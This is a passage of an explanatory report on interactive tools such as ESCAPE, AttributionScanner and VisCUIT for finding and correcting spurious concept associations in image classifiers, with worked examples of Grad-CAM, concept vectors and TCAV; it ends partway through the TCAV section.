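# Interactive tools for finding spurious concept associations in image classifiers and correcting their attention during training

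## What a spurious correlation is and what these tools show

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" and "dog". Engineers collect labelled pictures rather than writing a description of each animal, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Training can use anything in the pictures that separates the classes, including things that have nothing to do with the animals. If nearly all the dogs stand on grass and nearly all the cats sit indoors, grass is good evidence for "dog". A classifier that relies on grass will do well on similar pictures but misclassify a cat on a lawn.

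Researchers call grass in this example a spurious correlation, meaning a feature that occurs with a class in the training data but does not define it. Other names are shortcut learning and the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, argue that the communities using these names study the same problem but mostly cite only their own members. Their examples include a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and a pneumonia detector that relied on marks hospitals leave on their X-rays. Both the marks and the rate of pneumonia differed between hospitals.

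This report is about interactive tools with which a person looks for such links, tests whether a classifier relies on them, and corrects it.

*UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, counts a label *y* and an attribute *a* as a spurious pair when P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. In a dataset of 1,000 dogs and 1,000 cats, with 900 of the dogs and 100 of the cats on grass, a random picture shows a dog half the time, but a random picture with grass shows a dog 90% of the time. This test is only part of the definition, because a dog's muzzle also passes it and is a good reason to answer "dog". *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses a stricter definition, in which a feature is spurious if it predicts a concept but is not causally necessary for it. Someone who knows what a dog is can judge causal necessity, which counting can't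 establish, and this is the simplest argument for involving a person.

A correlation in the data also doesn't always cause a fault in the model. Dogs in the training pictures may wear collars more often than cats do, but the classifier may not use collars to tell them apart. *UNMASK* distinguishes all the attributes that correlate with a label from the smaller set that the trained model exploits.

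### Misleading and missing associations

*ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents one of the main tools in this field, built around the cat and dog example, and divides the classifier's faults into two types. A misleading association is a pattern that appears disproportionately in one class, such as grass with dogs, so the model misclassifies members of the other class when they show it. A missing association is a pattern that can occur in a class but that the model never learned to connect with it. For example, a classifier trained without any black cats has had no chance to learn that a cat can be black.

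Missing and false links often come from the same gap in the data. A training set with black dogs but no black cats lacks a link between black and "cat" and supplies a false one between black and "dog". False links are easier for a person to spot. Grass, for example, is visible in hundreds of training pictures, but people usually notice that black cats are missing only when black cats turn up among the errors.

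Ahn and colleagues also distinguish patterns in the data from the model's behavior, and this report uses their terms. *Association* is how much more strongly a concept correlates with one class than with another in the training images. *Attribution* is how much a prediction, especially a wrong one, depends on the concept.

### Why average accuracy hides the fault

The usual measure of a classifier is the share of test pictures that it gets right. Suppose the cat and dog classifier faces 2,000 test pictures with the same mixture as its training set:

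| Group | Pictures | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats indoors | 900 | 98% | 882 |
| Dogs on grass | 900 | 98% | 882 |
| Cats on grass | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Dogs indoors | 100 | 70% | 70 |
| All | 2,000 | 94.7% | 1,894 |

The classifier is 94.7% accurate overall but gets four in ten of the cats on grass wrong. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the combination of class and spurious feature where the model does worst, here 60%. Unlike overall accuracy, it does not depend on how many images are in each group. If all four rows had equal numbers of images, the same classifier's overall accuracy would be 81.5%, and its worst-group accuracy would still be 60%.

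Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found a gap of this kind in Waterbirds, a dataset they built for the purpose. It places photographs of birds on backgrounds of water or land that usually match the type of bird. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A standard network's test accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% in the worst group. Its training accuracy was close to 100% in every group, so what it learned from the few rare examples did not carry over to new ones. When a network was trained the same way to classify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the spurious feature, its accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group.

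Waterbirds is artificial, and its creators chose how imbalanced to make it. In *MetaShift*, Liang and Zou (2022) tested natural photographs in a setup close to the example here, with most cats indoors and most dogs outdoors. They kept the training set at 1,700 pictures and varied the share from the minority groups, outdoor cats and indoor dogs. The test set had equal numbers of majority and minority pictures. When minority pictures made up 12% of the training set, standard training reached 84.0% accuracy on average and 71.5% in the worst group. At 1%, about 17 pictures, accuracy fell to 75.9% and 56.2%. The software they used gives minority pictures some extra weight even in its standard mode, so training without that weight might have done worse.

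*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image models, left out MetaShift after a manual check of its cat and dog pictures found several with the wrong animal or without the object named in the label. Some of the errors counted in the worst group may therefore be correct answers to mislabelled pictures. Bad test labels are less likely to explain the fall from 71.5% to 56.2%, since they would lower both scores.

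Delzer and Bender point out that the pictures engineers set aside for testing usually come from the same source as the training pictures and share their bias. If the test set had no cats on grass and no dogs indoors, the classifier described above would score 98%, and nobody would suspect a problem. Computing worst-group accuracy also requires someone to have thought of grass and marked which pictures contain it, so the measure is excellent for checking a suspected correlation but can't be used to find one nobody suspects.

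### Layers, activations and concepts

To find possible spurious correlations that nobody has named yet, the tools look inside the classifier, which is a neural network that processes a picture in a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous one produced and computes new ones, its *activations*. In a convolutional network, the type most of these tools were built for, a layer's activations form a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each grid records where in the picture the network has detected a certain pattern. Later layers respond to larger and more meaningful things, such as parts of objects, and still keep a rough record of position. The layer that Ahn and colleagues chose in ResNet50, a common network, has 2,048 feature maps of 8 by 8 positions, or 131,072 numbers for every picture.

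Treating those numbers as coordinates makes each picture a point in a high-dimensional space, the *activation space* of that layer, where pictures that the network treats alike lie close together. The tools flatten this space so that people can look at it. ESCAPE uses UMAP, which places the points on a plane while keeping neighbours together as far as possible. The resulting scatter plot has one circle per test picture, with mistakes shown as larger, filled circles. One expert clicked on a region and got a set of pictures with grass in them. The model had labelled all of them as dogs, though a few were cats. Two dimensions cannot preserve all the distances of the original space, so a cluster in the plot is a hint about the model and needs a further test.

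The further test requires a way to define "grass" for the computer. In these tools, a *concept* is a visual property that a person can name, represented by a handful of image patches. The software cuts pictures into segments, and the person picks out some that show grass. The network processes these patches as it would whole pictures, turning each one into a point in the same activation space. The average of these points is the *concept vector*, a single location or direction that represents grass. The software can then calculate how closely the cats and the dogs each align with it.

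*Fine-tuning* is the further training of an already trained network, usually on a small set of pictures. It requires the least computation of any way to change a model's behavior without retraining it from scratch, and most of the corrections described later depend on it.

### Heatmaps, and two meanings of "attention"

The other common way to inspect a classifier is to lay a heatmap over the picture, with warm colours on the regions that contributed to the answer. In *Efficient Human-in-the-loop System for Guiding DNNs Attention*, He, Yang and colleagues (2022) show a heatmap for a network that had learned to recognise boats from photographs in which every boat was on a river or at sea. The warm colours are on the waves and the coastline, and hardly on the boat.

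Most of the tools draw these maps with Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced. It takes the feature maps of a late layer and adds them up, each weighted by how much it matters to the class in question:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here *yᶜ* is the network's raw score for class *c*, and *Aᵏ* is the *k*-th feature map, a grid with *Z* cells. The derivative, or gradient, is the rate at which the class score changes as the activation in one cell changes. Averaging the gradients over the grid gives the feature map's weight. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero.

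A case with two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells is small enough to do by hand. In the picture a dog fills the top left and grass the bottom right. The first feature map has the value 2 in the top left and zeros elsewhere, and its mean gradient for "dog" is 0.5. The second has the value 4 in the bottom right, with a mean gradient of 0.125. Then

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+0.125\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

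The map shows 1 on the dog and 0.5 on the grass. The network responded twice as strongly to the grass as to the dog, but the "dog" score is only a quarter as sensitive to the grass response. The grass value is still far from zero, so a person who sees this map has reason to be suspicious.

If the second gradient had been −0.125, the bottom-right value would have been −0.5, and ReLU would have set it to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because those regions probably belong to other classes, and they found that the maps located objects less well without this step. However, the step also hides evidence against a class. If grass counts against "cat", the "cat" map of a cat on a lawn won't show this, and the user would need the "dog" map of the same picture to see it.

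The maps are also coarse and approximate. For the networks in the original paper, the last convolutional layer gives a map of only 14 by 14 cells, which the software stretches over the whole photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues tested the maps by covering patches of 2,510 pictures and recording how the score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the Grad-CAM maps was only 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement, though the older methods in the comparison did worse, at 0.168 to 0.220.

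Papers on these tools call such a heatmap the model's "attention", which can be confused with the attention weights in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models and many recent vision models. Attention weights are numbers inside the network that control how much each part of the input draws on every other part. Software computes a Grad-CAM map afterwards, for one class, from the gradients. *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses "attention" to mean the heatmap when it describes adjusting a model's attention. From here on, "attention map" also means the heatmap.

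Transformers also learn spurious correlations. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports one that had linked graffiti with the class "freight car". Large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, make similar mistakes. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 spurious correlations from such models. In one case, a model took a person to be wet because there was a lake nearby. The models it tested answered fewer than half the questions correctly in most categories of the collection.

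### Two kinds of tool

The tools fall into two families. Those in the first, such as ESCAPE, display links between concepts and classes. In ESCAPE, the person defines a concept such as "grass" from image patches, and the tool plots how strongly grass is associated with dogs in the training data and how much it contributes to the model's mistakes. Tools in the second family show attention maps and let the person correct them. In the system of Gao and colleagues, people redraw the map, and a training method called GRADIA fine-tunes the network to match it. He and colleagues replaced drawing with clicks, using the left button for regions the model should use and the right for regions it should ignore. A newer design, described in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), does not use a map in its human trials, where people only accept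 or reject artificially altered images.

The choice between the families of tools depends on the fault. Gao and colleagues distinguish intrinsic attention, on features that bear on the task, from contextual attention, on things that merely tend to appear nearby. When the task is to tell men from women, a beard is intrinsic and a bicycle next to the man is contextual. A heatmap shows that the model is attending to the bicycle, and a person can correct this without naming it. But a heatmap shows only where the evidence was, not what it was. If the model mistakes a black cat for a dog because of its colour, the heatmap may still highlight the cat, as it should. A person can test whether colour is the problem with a concept made of black patches, but not by redrawing the heatmap.

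Both families work in a loop of inspecting the errors, correcting the model or its data, and checking the result, repeated as often as necessary. Selvaraju and colleagues did one round by hand before most of these tools existed. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It did well on other pictures from the same search and scored 82% in the test. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then checked the data and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and trained again, and the new model scored 90% on a more balanced test set. The score could have risen for reasons other than a weaker reliance on gender, and they also drew new heatmaps for both models.

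## Finding the errors worth inspecting

The last example had two classes, doctors and nurses, with 250 training pictures each, few enough for the researchers to survey by hand. A practitioner with twenty classes and thousands of test pictures has to choose where to look first. Some tools start from the pairs of classes that the model confuses. Others start from *slices*, which are subsets of the data that share a property and on which the model behaves similarly.

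### Confident errors in ESCAPE

ESCAPE opens with a confusion matrix, a table that counts the test pictures for each combination of true and predicted class. Each cell with errors has a pink circle for all the errors and, inside it, a dark red circle for those the model made with high confidence. Red bars beside the class names show the number of confident errors in each class.

Ahn and colleagues call the confident errors *unknown unknowns* and the rest *known unknowns*. If a model gives a cat a 55% probability of being a dog, the narrow margin is a warning, and an engineer could send such pictures to a person for review. At 95% there is no warning. ESCAPE measures the difference with the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probability and the truth. For two classes it can be written as

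$$B=(p-y)^2$$

where *p* is the probability the model gives to "dog", and *y* is 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat. The cat at 55% scores 0.30 and the cat at 95% scores 0.90. Correct predictions score below 0.25, and a score of 1 means complete certainty in the wrong class. The user can filter the pictures by this score.

Confident errors are a sensible place to look for misleading associations, because a model that treats grass as strong evidence for "dog" will confidently label a cat on a lawn as a dog. They may be less useful for finding missing associations. A model trained without black cats might assign nearly equal probabilities to "cat" and "dog" when shown a black cat, and a user who inspects only confident errors would miss that image.

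### The scatter plot and the four cases

Once the user picks two classes, ESCAPE limits its other views to that pair. In the UMAP scatter plot, the outline of each circle shows the true class, and the shade of a filled circle distinguishes high-confidence errors from low-confidence ones. Hovering over a circle shows the image and its nearest neighbours.

One of the two experts who tried the system first displayed only the cats that the model had classified as dogs with high confidence. Some of these cats were photographed with people. When he displayed the correct predictions again, the images of cats with people appeared among images of dogs with yellow or white fur. He guessed that the model had mistaken human skin for light fur. He would have been unlikely to guess this from the errors alone, because the light fur was in the dog pictures.

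The *Contrastive Analysis View* supports this kind of comparison. When the user clicks on a region of the plot, its pictures appear in four panels: cats classified as cats, dogs classified as cats, cats classified as dogs, and dogs classified as dogs. An arrow connects each true class to each predicted class, with thicker arrows representing more pictures.

Comparing the errors with the correct cases matters because a feature that all the errors share may be just as common in the correct cases. In the previous section's table, the classifier gets 58 cats wrong, and 40 of them (69%) are on grass, compared with 6% of the cats it gets right. Whiskers, however, would be visible in nearly all the cats in both groups. People seem to look for such contrasts anyway. In ESCAPE's user study, 8 of the 11 participants who had only a basic tool compared errors with correct cases on their own initiative.

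Ahn and colleagues also demonstrate the view on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs in 20 classes. In one region of the view, the birds that the model classified correctly were in front of trees, while those it misclassified as aeroplanes were behind fences or in cages and shelters. This suggested that the model may associate straight lines with aeroplanes, which a user could test by defining straight lines as a concept.

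ESCAPE may slow down when it draws more than about 15,000 visual elements (pictures and image segments). The test split of CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that researchers often use for these experiments, already has about 20,000 pictures. Ahn and colleagues suggest keeping all the errors and leaving out some correct predictions at random. This would make regions look more error-prone than they are. For example, a region with 10 errors and 90 correct predictions has an error rate of 10%, but if the software leaves out two-thirds of the correct ones, the plot shows 10 errors among 40 circles, or 25%.

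*ASAP* (2026), a newer tool for examining detectors of AI-generated images, gets around the limit by not drawing individual pictures. It divides the plane into a grid, 30 by 30 cells by default, and gives each cell a small symbol that summarises how the detector performed on the pictures inside it. The number of symbols does not grow with the dataset, but the user has to open a cell to see its pictures.

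### Class pairs or slices

If a dataset records the background or weather for each image, software can group the images into slices by these attributes and compute the classifier's accuracy on each slice. Most datasets don't record such attributes, so slice discovery algorithms group images by the classifier's activations, or by the output of another network, and look for groups with many errors.

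*VisCUIT* (Lee, Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive tool built on one of these algorithms. It clusters images by their activations in the classifier's last layer and lists the clusters whose accuracy is less than half the overall accuracy. It then pairs each failing cluster with the most similar cluster on which the model does well. The demonstration used a classifier that detects smiles, trained on a dataset in which the researchers had deliberately made black hair common among smiling people. The heatmap highlighted the forehead, near the hair, for a failing cluster of black-haired people, and the mouth for the matching successful cluster.

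VisCUIT also sorts the network's most active neurons into three columns: those active only for the failing group, only for the successful group, or for both. Clicking a neuron shows the image patches that activate it most. For one puzzling group with 40% accuracy, the patches showed text and textures unrelated to faces. Brightening the dark backgrounds revealed that the images were of smiling athletes in stadiums. The users in these examples are hypothetical, so the examples illustrate the design but don't measure how much it helps.

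The cut-off at half the overall accuracy is strict. The example classifier is 94.7% accurate overall, so the list would include only clusters below about 47% accuracy and would omit the cats on grass, which are at 60%.

Ahn and colleagues chose class pairs, arguing that a confusion matrix clearly shows which classes the model confuses and that telling classes apart is the model's job. They acknowledge that slices are better at finding similar pictures spread over several classes. If a watermark misled a model about cats, dogs and horses, for example, a confusion matrix would scatter those pictures over several cells, but a single slice could hold them all.

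A class pair also gives the user a specific question, such as whether grass is associated more with dogs than with cats, but the answer applies only to that pair. In the Pascal VOC demonstration, red and blue stripes were associated more with aeroplanes than with birds, but more with trains than with aeroplanes. Twenty classes make 190 pairs, which the user inspects one at a time. A list of slices can be much shorter, but the user has to work out what the images in each slice have in common.

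### AttributionScanner and correct answers for the wrong reason

A list of errors doesn't highlight predictions that are right for the wrong reason. The example classifier gets 882 of the 900 dogs on grass right, perhaps because of the grass. ESCAPE draws these 882 as hollow circles, like any other correct prediction. Gao and colleagues' reasonability matrix (covered in a later section) sorts individual predictions by whether the answer is right and whether the heatmap makes sense. In *AttributionScanner*, Xuan, Ono and colleagues (2024) look for the same fault in whole slices.

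They form the slices from what the model used in each picture. The software computes a Grad-CAM map, scales its values to add up to 1, and uses them as weights when it averages the activations over the positions in the picture:

$$F_W=\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}F_{ij}$$

Here *Fᵢⱼ* is the list of activations at one position and *Wᵢⱼ* is the weight of that position. In the two-by-two example of the previous section, the dog feature map had a 2 in one cell and the grass feature map had a 4 in another. Their plain averages over the four cells are 0.5 for dog and 1 for grass. The heatmap had 1 on the dog and 0.5 on the grass, so the weights are two-thirds and one-third, and both weighted averages are 1.33. With this weighting, pictures with similar content can end up far apart if the model used different parts of them.

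UMAP then reduces these lists to two dimensions, and K-means clustering divides the resulting points into slices. The software increases the number of slices until the members of each have an average cosine similarity of 0.8 to the slice's centre. None of these steps requires metadata about the images. The process produced 50 slices for a hair colour classifier and 46 for a classifier trained on Waterbirds, the artificial bird dataset.

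The *Attribution Mosaic* displays the slices as tiles on the plane. Each tile contains a synthetic image. To make it, the software starts from the average of the slice's pictures and adjusts the pixels until the network's activations approach the average for the slice. A tile may show strands of grey hair, for example, or a mouth. The colour of its border can show the slice's accuracy or another measure, and the user can open a slice to see the real pictures with their heatmaps. The synthetic images are not always easy to read. Two of the ten machine learning experts who tried the tool were neutral or somewhat disagreed when asked whether they could understand a slice from its synthetic image alone.

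The hair colour classifier, which separated grey hair from all other colours in CelebA, was 98.03% accurate. The experts found slices on which it was 100% accurate but relied on the mouth or eyes. Sorting by accuracy would have ranked these slices among the safest. In a slice with 72.41% accuracy, the model had used the background. Another slice contained mislabelled pictures, which would have looked like ordinary model errors in a confusion matrix.

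A user who has judged one slice doesn't need to judge all the others from scratch. The user marks it as "core", meaning that the model relied on the right thing, or as "spurious", and an algorithm called label spreading estimates a score between 0 and 1 for the rest:

$$Y^{(t+1)}=\alpha TY^{(t)}+(1-\alpha)Y$$

*Y* holds the user's marks, *Y⁽ᵗ⁾* the scores after *t* rounds, and *T* the similarities between pictures, which decrease quickly with distance on the plane. In each round, a picture's score moves towards the average of its neighbours' scores, while the second term keeps the result close to the user's marks. The constant *α* sets the balance between these two effects.

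To correct the model, the software takes the slices marked as spurious and adds random noise to the regions that the heatmaps highlight. It then retrains the model on the altered pictures, in which the background or mouth is a less reliable clue. Xuan and colleagues compared the original models with models retrained on the slices that experts had marked, and with models retrained on slices chosen by label spreading:

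| Model | Accuracy | With noise on spurious regions | With noise on core regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair, original | 98.0% | 97.2% | 97.6% |
| Hair, marked slices | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| Hair, label spreading | 98.1% | 98.2% | 96.0% |
| Birds, original | 85.7% | 83.0% | 82.8% |
| Birds, marked slices | 89.6% | 86.4% | 79.8% |
| Birds, label spreading | 90.4% | 87.4% | 77.9% |

A model that relies on the right features should lose more accuracy when noise covers those features than when it covers spurious ones. The original hair classifier lost slightly more when noise covered the spurious regions. After retraining, both models depended more on the core regions, and the change was larger with label spreading than with the experts' marks alone. Accuracy rose by almost five percentage points for birds but hardly at all for hair, where there was little room to improve.

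These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Retraining adds noise to spurious regions, and so does one of the tests, so a retrained model may do better on that test simply because it was trained on similar images. The evaluation lacks a useful comparison, a model retrained with noise in randomly chosen slices. It also leaves out worst-group accuracy, although Waterbirds includes the group labels needed to compute it. Eight of the ten experts strongly agreed that the tool helps to validate models, but nobody measured how many faults they would have found without it.

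Flattening also matters more in AttributionScanner than in ESCAPE. If UMAP places two unrelated pictures next to each other in ESCAPE, a person can look at them and move on. In AttributionScanner, the slices and the spread labels both depend on the flattened positions, so a picture placed near unrelated ones can get a wrong score and then noise in the wrong place. The positions also depend on UMAP's settings, and Xuan and colleagues had it consider 5 neighbours per picture for hair and 20 for birds. They ask users to verify the scores and warn that label spreading assumes spurious slices lie far from core ones. With many classes, slices of huskies and king penguins could be far apart even though the model uses the right features for both.

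Errors are also harder to find when the heatmaps are poor or when exceptions to the spurious pattern are rare. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy, an older method that clusters heatmaps directly. It works well on a simple case in which half of the handwritten zeros are red and all other digits are white, separating the zeros the model recognised by colour from those it recognised by shape. In their harder tests, SpRAy struggled when the features were complex or when very few pictures broke the pattern. The second weakness is serious because spurious correlations are strongest when few pictures break the pattern.

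*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes a search that starts from the concepts inside a vision transformer rather than from errors or slices. It maps these concepts and picks out those that the model relies on for a class but that rarely occur with that class in a broad mixture of three image collections. The method found suspicious concepts for freight cars and hummingbirds without anyone inspecting pictures. But the rarity requirement would probably make it miss a spurious association between dogs and grass, because dogs are often on grass.

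### Whether slices lead people to correct conclusions

A slice is only useful if a person who looks at it reaches a true conclusion about the model. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computer science students with some machine learning experience. The model had to detect objects such as giraffes, skis and broccoli in photographs. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 pictures and described in words where the model did badly, which gave 180 hypotheses. Some groups came from two slice discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, and the others were random selections of errors. The students didn't know which were which.

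The researchers then checked each hypothesis on a new sample of up to 40 matching pictures. They counted it as correct if the model's accuracy there was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for the whole class. They found enough pictures to check 136 of the hypotheses:

| Source of the pictures | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

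Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. So a good algorithm can help, but about a quarter of the conclusions were false even with Domino, and about half were false with PlaneSpot. The results also provide little evidence about rare groups, because the researchers excluded any hypothesis for which they found fewer than 15 matching pictures.

The students marked how many of the 20 pictures in a slice fitted their description, but this number had almost no correlation (0.06) with whether their hypothesis was correct. When at least 15 pictures fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% across all the algorithms' slices.

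Johnson and colleagues think the cause is that the algorithms look for errors. Suppose the cat and dog classifier correctly classifies 98% of 500 pictures of cats on sofas. An algorithm that favours errors may gather the ten misclassified pictures into one slice. The user sees them and concludes that sofas are the problem, even though the model does as well on sofas as anywhere else indoors. A company that acted on this conclusion would waste effort collecting more pictures of cats on sofas.

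The students also disagreed about what they saw. Three students examined each slice, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the algorithms' slices. For 30%, all three descriptions were different. Some students wanted to see more than the 20 pictures, and one asked to retrieve others from the dataset to check how good the hypothesis was.

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for object detectors, which also locate objects in the picture. The user can type a description or select a region of a plot, and the tool forms a slice and computes its error rates. One of six experts who tried it suspected that snow caused a car detector to fail. His search returned a slice with 5 false alarms and 8 missed cars, a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27. These figures imply only three correct detections.

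The low figures don't establish that snow causes the errors. The search covers the detector's errors, and the software adds correct detections only if they are close to those errors in activation space, so the figures may leave out other cars that the detector found in the snow. A fair test needs all the snowy pictures or a random sample of them. Johnson and colleagues tried to approximate this when they checked the students' hypotheses.

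VISLIX also uses language models to explain each slice in words, and the explanations can be wrong. For one slice of a dog detector, the explanation was that the model had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues thought it more likely that the towels and pillows had hidden part of the dog. Experts sometimes spotted groups of errors that the algorithm missed. One noticed a dense cluster in the plot of a person detector that the software had not listed as a slice. The pictures showed people with horses, and the precision there was 0.32. VISLIX forms its slices in ten dimensions and uses the flat plot only for display, so a cluster in the plot may not match a slice.

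*GH-ESD* (2025) proposes a different check, also for tasks that deal with individual objects. It scores how well each object fits a hypothesis and tests whether errors increase steadily with the score. If grass misleads the cat and dog classifier, cats on a full lawn should be misclassified more often than cats beside a strip of grass, and those more often than cats with no grass in the picture. Most methods instead treat a picture as either in a slice or out of it, so a few borderline pictures can change the result.

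## Defining a suspect concept and measuring its link to a class

A user who suspects grass after looking at the errors needs a concept vector for grass before ESCAPE can calculate the concept's association and attribution.

### From patches to a concept vector

The user picks one or two panels of the Contrastive Analysis View, such as cats classified as dogs, and the software cuts the images in them into segments. A second scatter plot shows each segment as a small rectangle, with similar segments close together. Clicking on a grass segment selects a group of ten neighbouring segments, most of which should also show grass. The user deletes any that don't and types in a name for the concept.

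The concept vector is the average of the patches' activations in one layer:

$$\mathbf{v}_c=\frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{s\in S_c}\mathbf{v}_s$$

Here *S_c* is the set of patches and **v**_s the activations for one patch. The concept's name doesn't affect the calculation, so if all ten patches happen to be bright and blurred, the vector represents brightness and blur as well as grass.

To measure how closely a picture matches the concept, Ahn and colleagues use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors:

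$$CA_{(x,c)}=\frac{\mathbf{v}_x\cdot\mathbf{v}_c}{\|\mathbf{v}_x\|\,\|\mathbf{v}_c\|}$$

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

This measure hardly separates one concept from another when it is used on the raw activations. The patches lie together in one part of the activation space, far from the whole pictures, so all the concept vectors make about the same angle with any given picture. To correct this, the software standardises the activations of both pictures and patches by subtracting the pictures' average and dividing by the pictures' standard deviation.

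Suppose a layer produced only two numbers per picture, one for green texture and one for bars, each with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 2. A picture of a dog on a lawn is at (23, 19), the grass concept at (22, 19) and a cage concept at (19, 22). Standardising moves them to (1.5, −0.5), (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1).

| Dog on a lawn | Similarity to grass | Similarity to cage |
|---|---|---|
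| Raw activations | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Standardised activations | 0.99 | −0.71 |

Standardising may not remove the whole problem, because an isolated patch differs from a full photograph in ways unrelated to its content, such as having no surroundings. Subtracting the pictures' average leaves that difference in every concept vector. The software next compares the concepts with one another, which should cancel some of it.

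### Absolute and exclusive ranks

A photograph of a lawn may resemble several concepts, such as grass, leaves and a green blanket. To find the pictures in which grass stands out, the software standardises the similarities again, within each picture and across all user-defined concepts. It keeps only the top concept for each picture, so a picture of a dog on a lawn behind a fence can count under grass or cage, but not both. It then ranks the pictures under each concept. Ahn and colleagues call this the exclusive association.

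The exclusive ranking therefore depends on which other concepts the user has defined. Adding a "leaves" concept may move some pictures from grass to leaves, even though the model and the pictures are unchanged. With only two concepts, standardising always gives the same two values, one positive and one negative, so the result shows which concept is closer but not by how much.

ESCAPE combines this ranking with the ranking by plain similarity. It uses the FREX score, which comes from topic modelling, where it picks out words that are both frequent in a topic and exclusive to it:

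$$CA_{comb}=\left(\frac{w}{ECDF_{ex}}+\frac{1-w}{ECDF_{raw}}\right)^{-1}$$

ECDF stands for empirical cumulative distribution function. It converts a rank into the share of pictures at or below it, so the best match gets 1 and a picture in the middle gets 0.5. The weight *w* sets the importance of exclusivity, and Ahn and colleagues set it to 0.2 without giving a reason. A picture with an exclusive rank of 0.9 and a raw rank of 0.6 scores

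$$\left(\frac{0.2}{0.9}+\frac{0.8}{0.6}\right)^{-1}\approx 0.64$$

An ordinary weighted average would give 0.66. The difference is larger when one of the ranks is very low. An exclusive rank of 0.1 and a raw rank of 0.9 give a weighted average of 0.74 but a combined score of 0.35, so a picture needs a reasonable rank on both lists to score well.

To test the combined score as a search tool, Ahn and colleagues ranked misclassified pictures by their score for a concept and measured what share of the top 5 and top 10 showed that concept. They report that the combined score did better overall than raw similarity across four settings. This is evidence that the tool can find good examples of a concept. It is weaker evidence for the measure of class association, which adds up the scores of all the training pictures, including those far down the ranking. They also didn't test the exclusive ranking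 on its own, so it is unclear how much each part contributes.

### Association with a class

ESCAPE's *between-class disparity* is the sum of the combined scores in one class minus the sum in the other:

$$D_c=\sum_{\text{dogs}}s_c(x)-\sum_{\text{cats}}s_c(x)$$

Here *s_c(x)* is the combined score of picture *x* for concept *c*. A value above zero means the concept is more strongly associated with dogs. The software computes this value on the training pictures to trace the fault to the data.

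Because the formula uses sums, the size of each class affects the result. Suppose grass is equally common among cats and dogs, with an average score of 0.5 in both classes, but the training set has 1,200 dogs and 800 cats. The disparity is then 600 − 400 = 200 in favour of dogs, even though grass is not associated with either class. Using averages instead of sums would give a disparity of zero. Unequal classes are a realistic concern because the researchers built a deliberately biased version of the cat and dog data by removing pictures showing a concept from the class in which it was rarer, which could make the classes unequal.

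The scores are also based on ranks, so some pictures always score highest. If every photograph were taken at sea, the software would still rank them by their similarity to grass and report a disparity. The user has to look at the top pictures to see whether they contain any grass.

### Attribution and TCAV

A collar concept could have a strong association with dogs even if the model ignored collars. Attribution is meant to settle this. ESCAPE measures it with a version of TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a method that Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The idea is to find out whether the score for a class would rise if a picture's activations moved a tiny step in the direction of the concept:

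$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x))\cdot \mathbf{v}_C^l$$

Here *f_l(x)* stands for the picture's activations in layer *l*, and *h* is the rest of the network, which turns them into a raw score for class *k*. The dot product of the gradient ∇*h* with the concept vector scaled to length 1 is the directional derivative, the rate at which the score changes in the concept's direction.

In the two-number layer, the grass direction (1, −0.5) becomes (0.89, −0.45) when scaled to length 1. If the gradient of the "dog" score for a cat on a lawn is (0.4, 0.1), the derivative along this direction is about 0.31, so more grass-like activations would raise the cat's "dog" score. If the gradient were (0.1, 0.4), the derivative would be about −0.09, and more grass-like activations would slightly lower the score.

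The TCAV score is the share of pictures with a positive derivative:

$$TCAV=\frac{|\{x\in X_k:S_{C,k,l}(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

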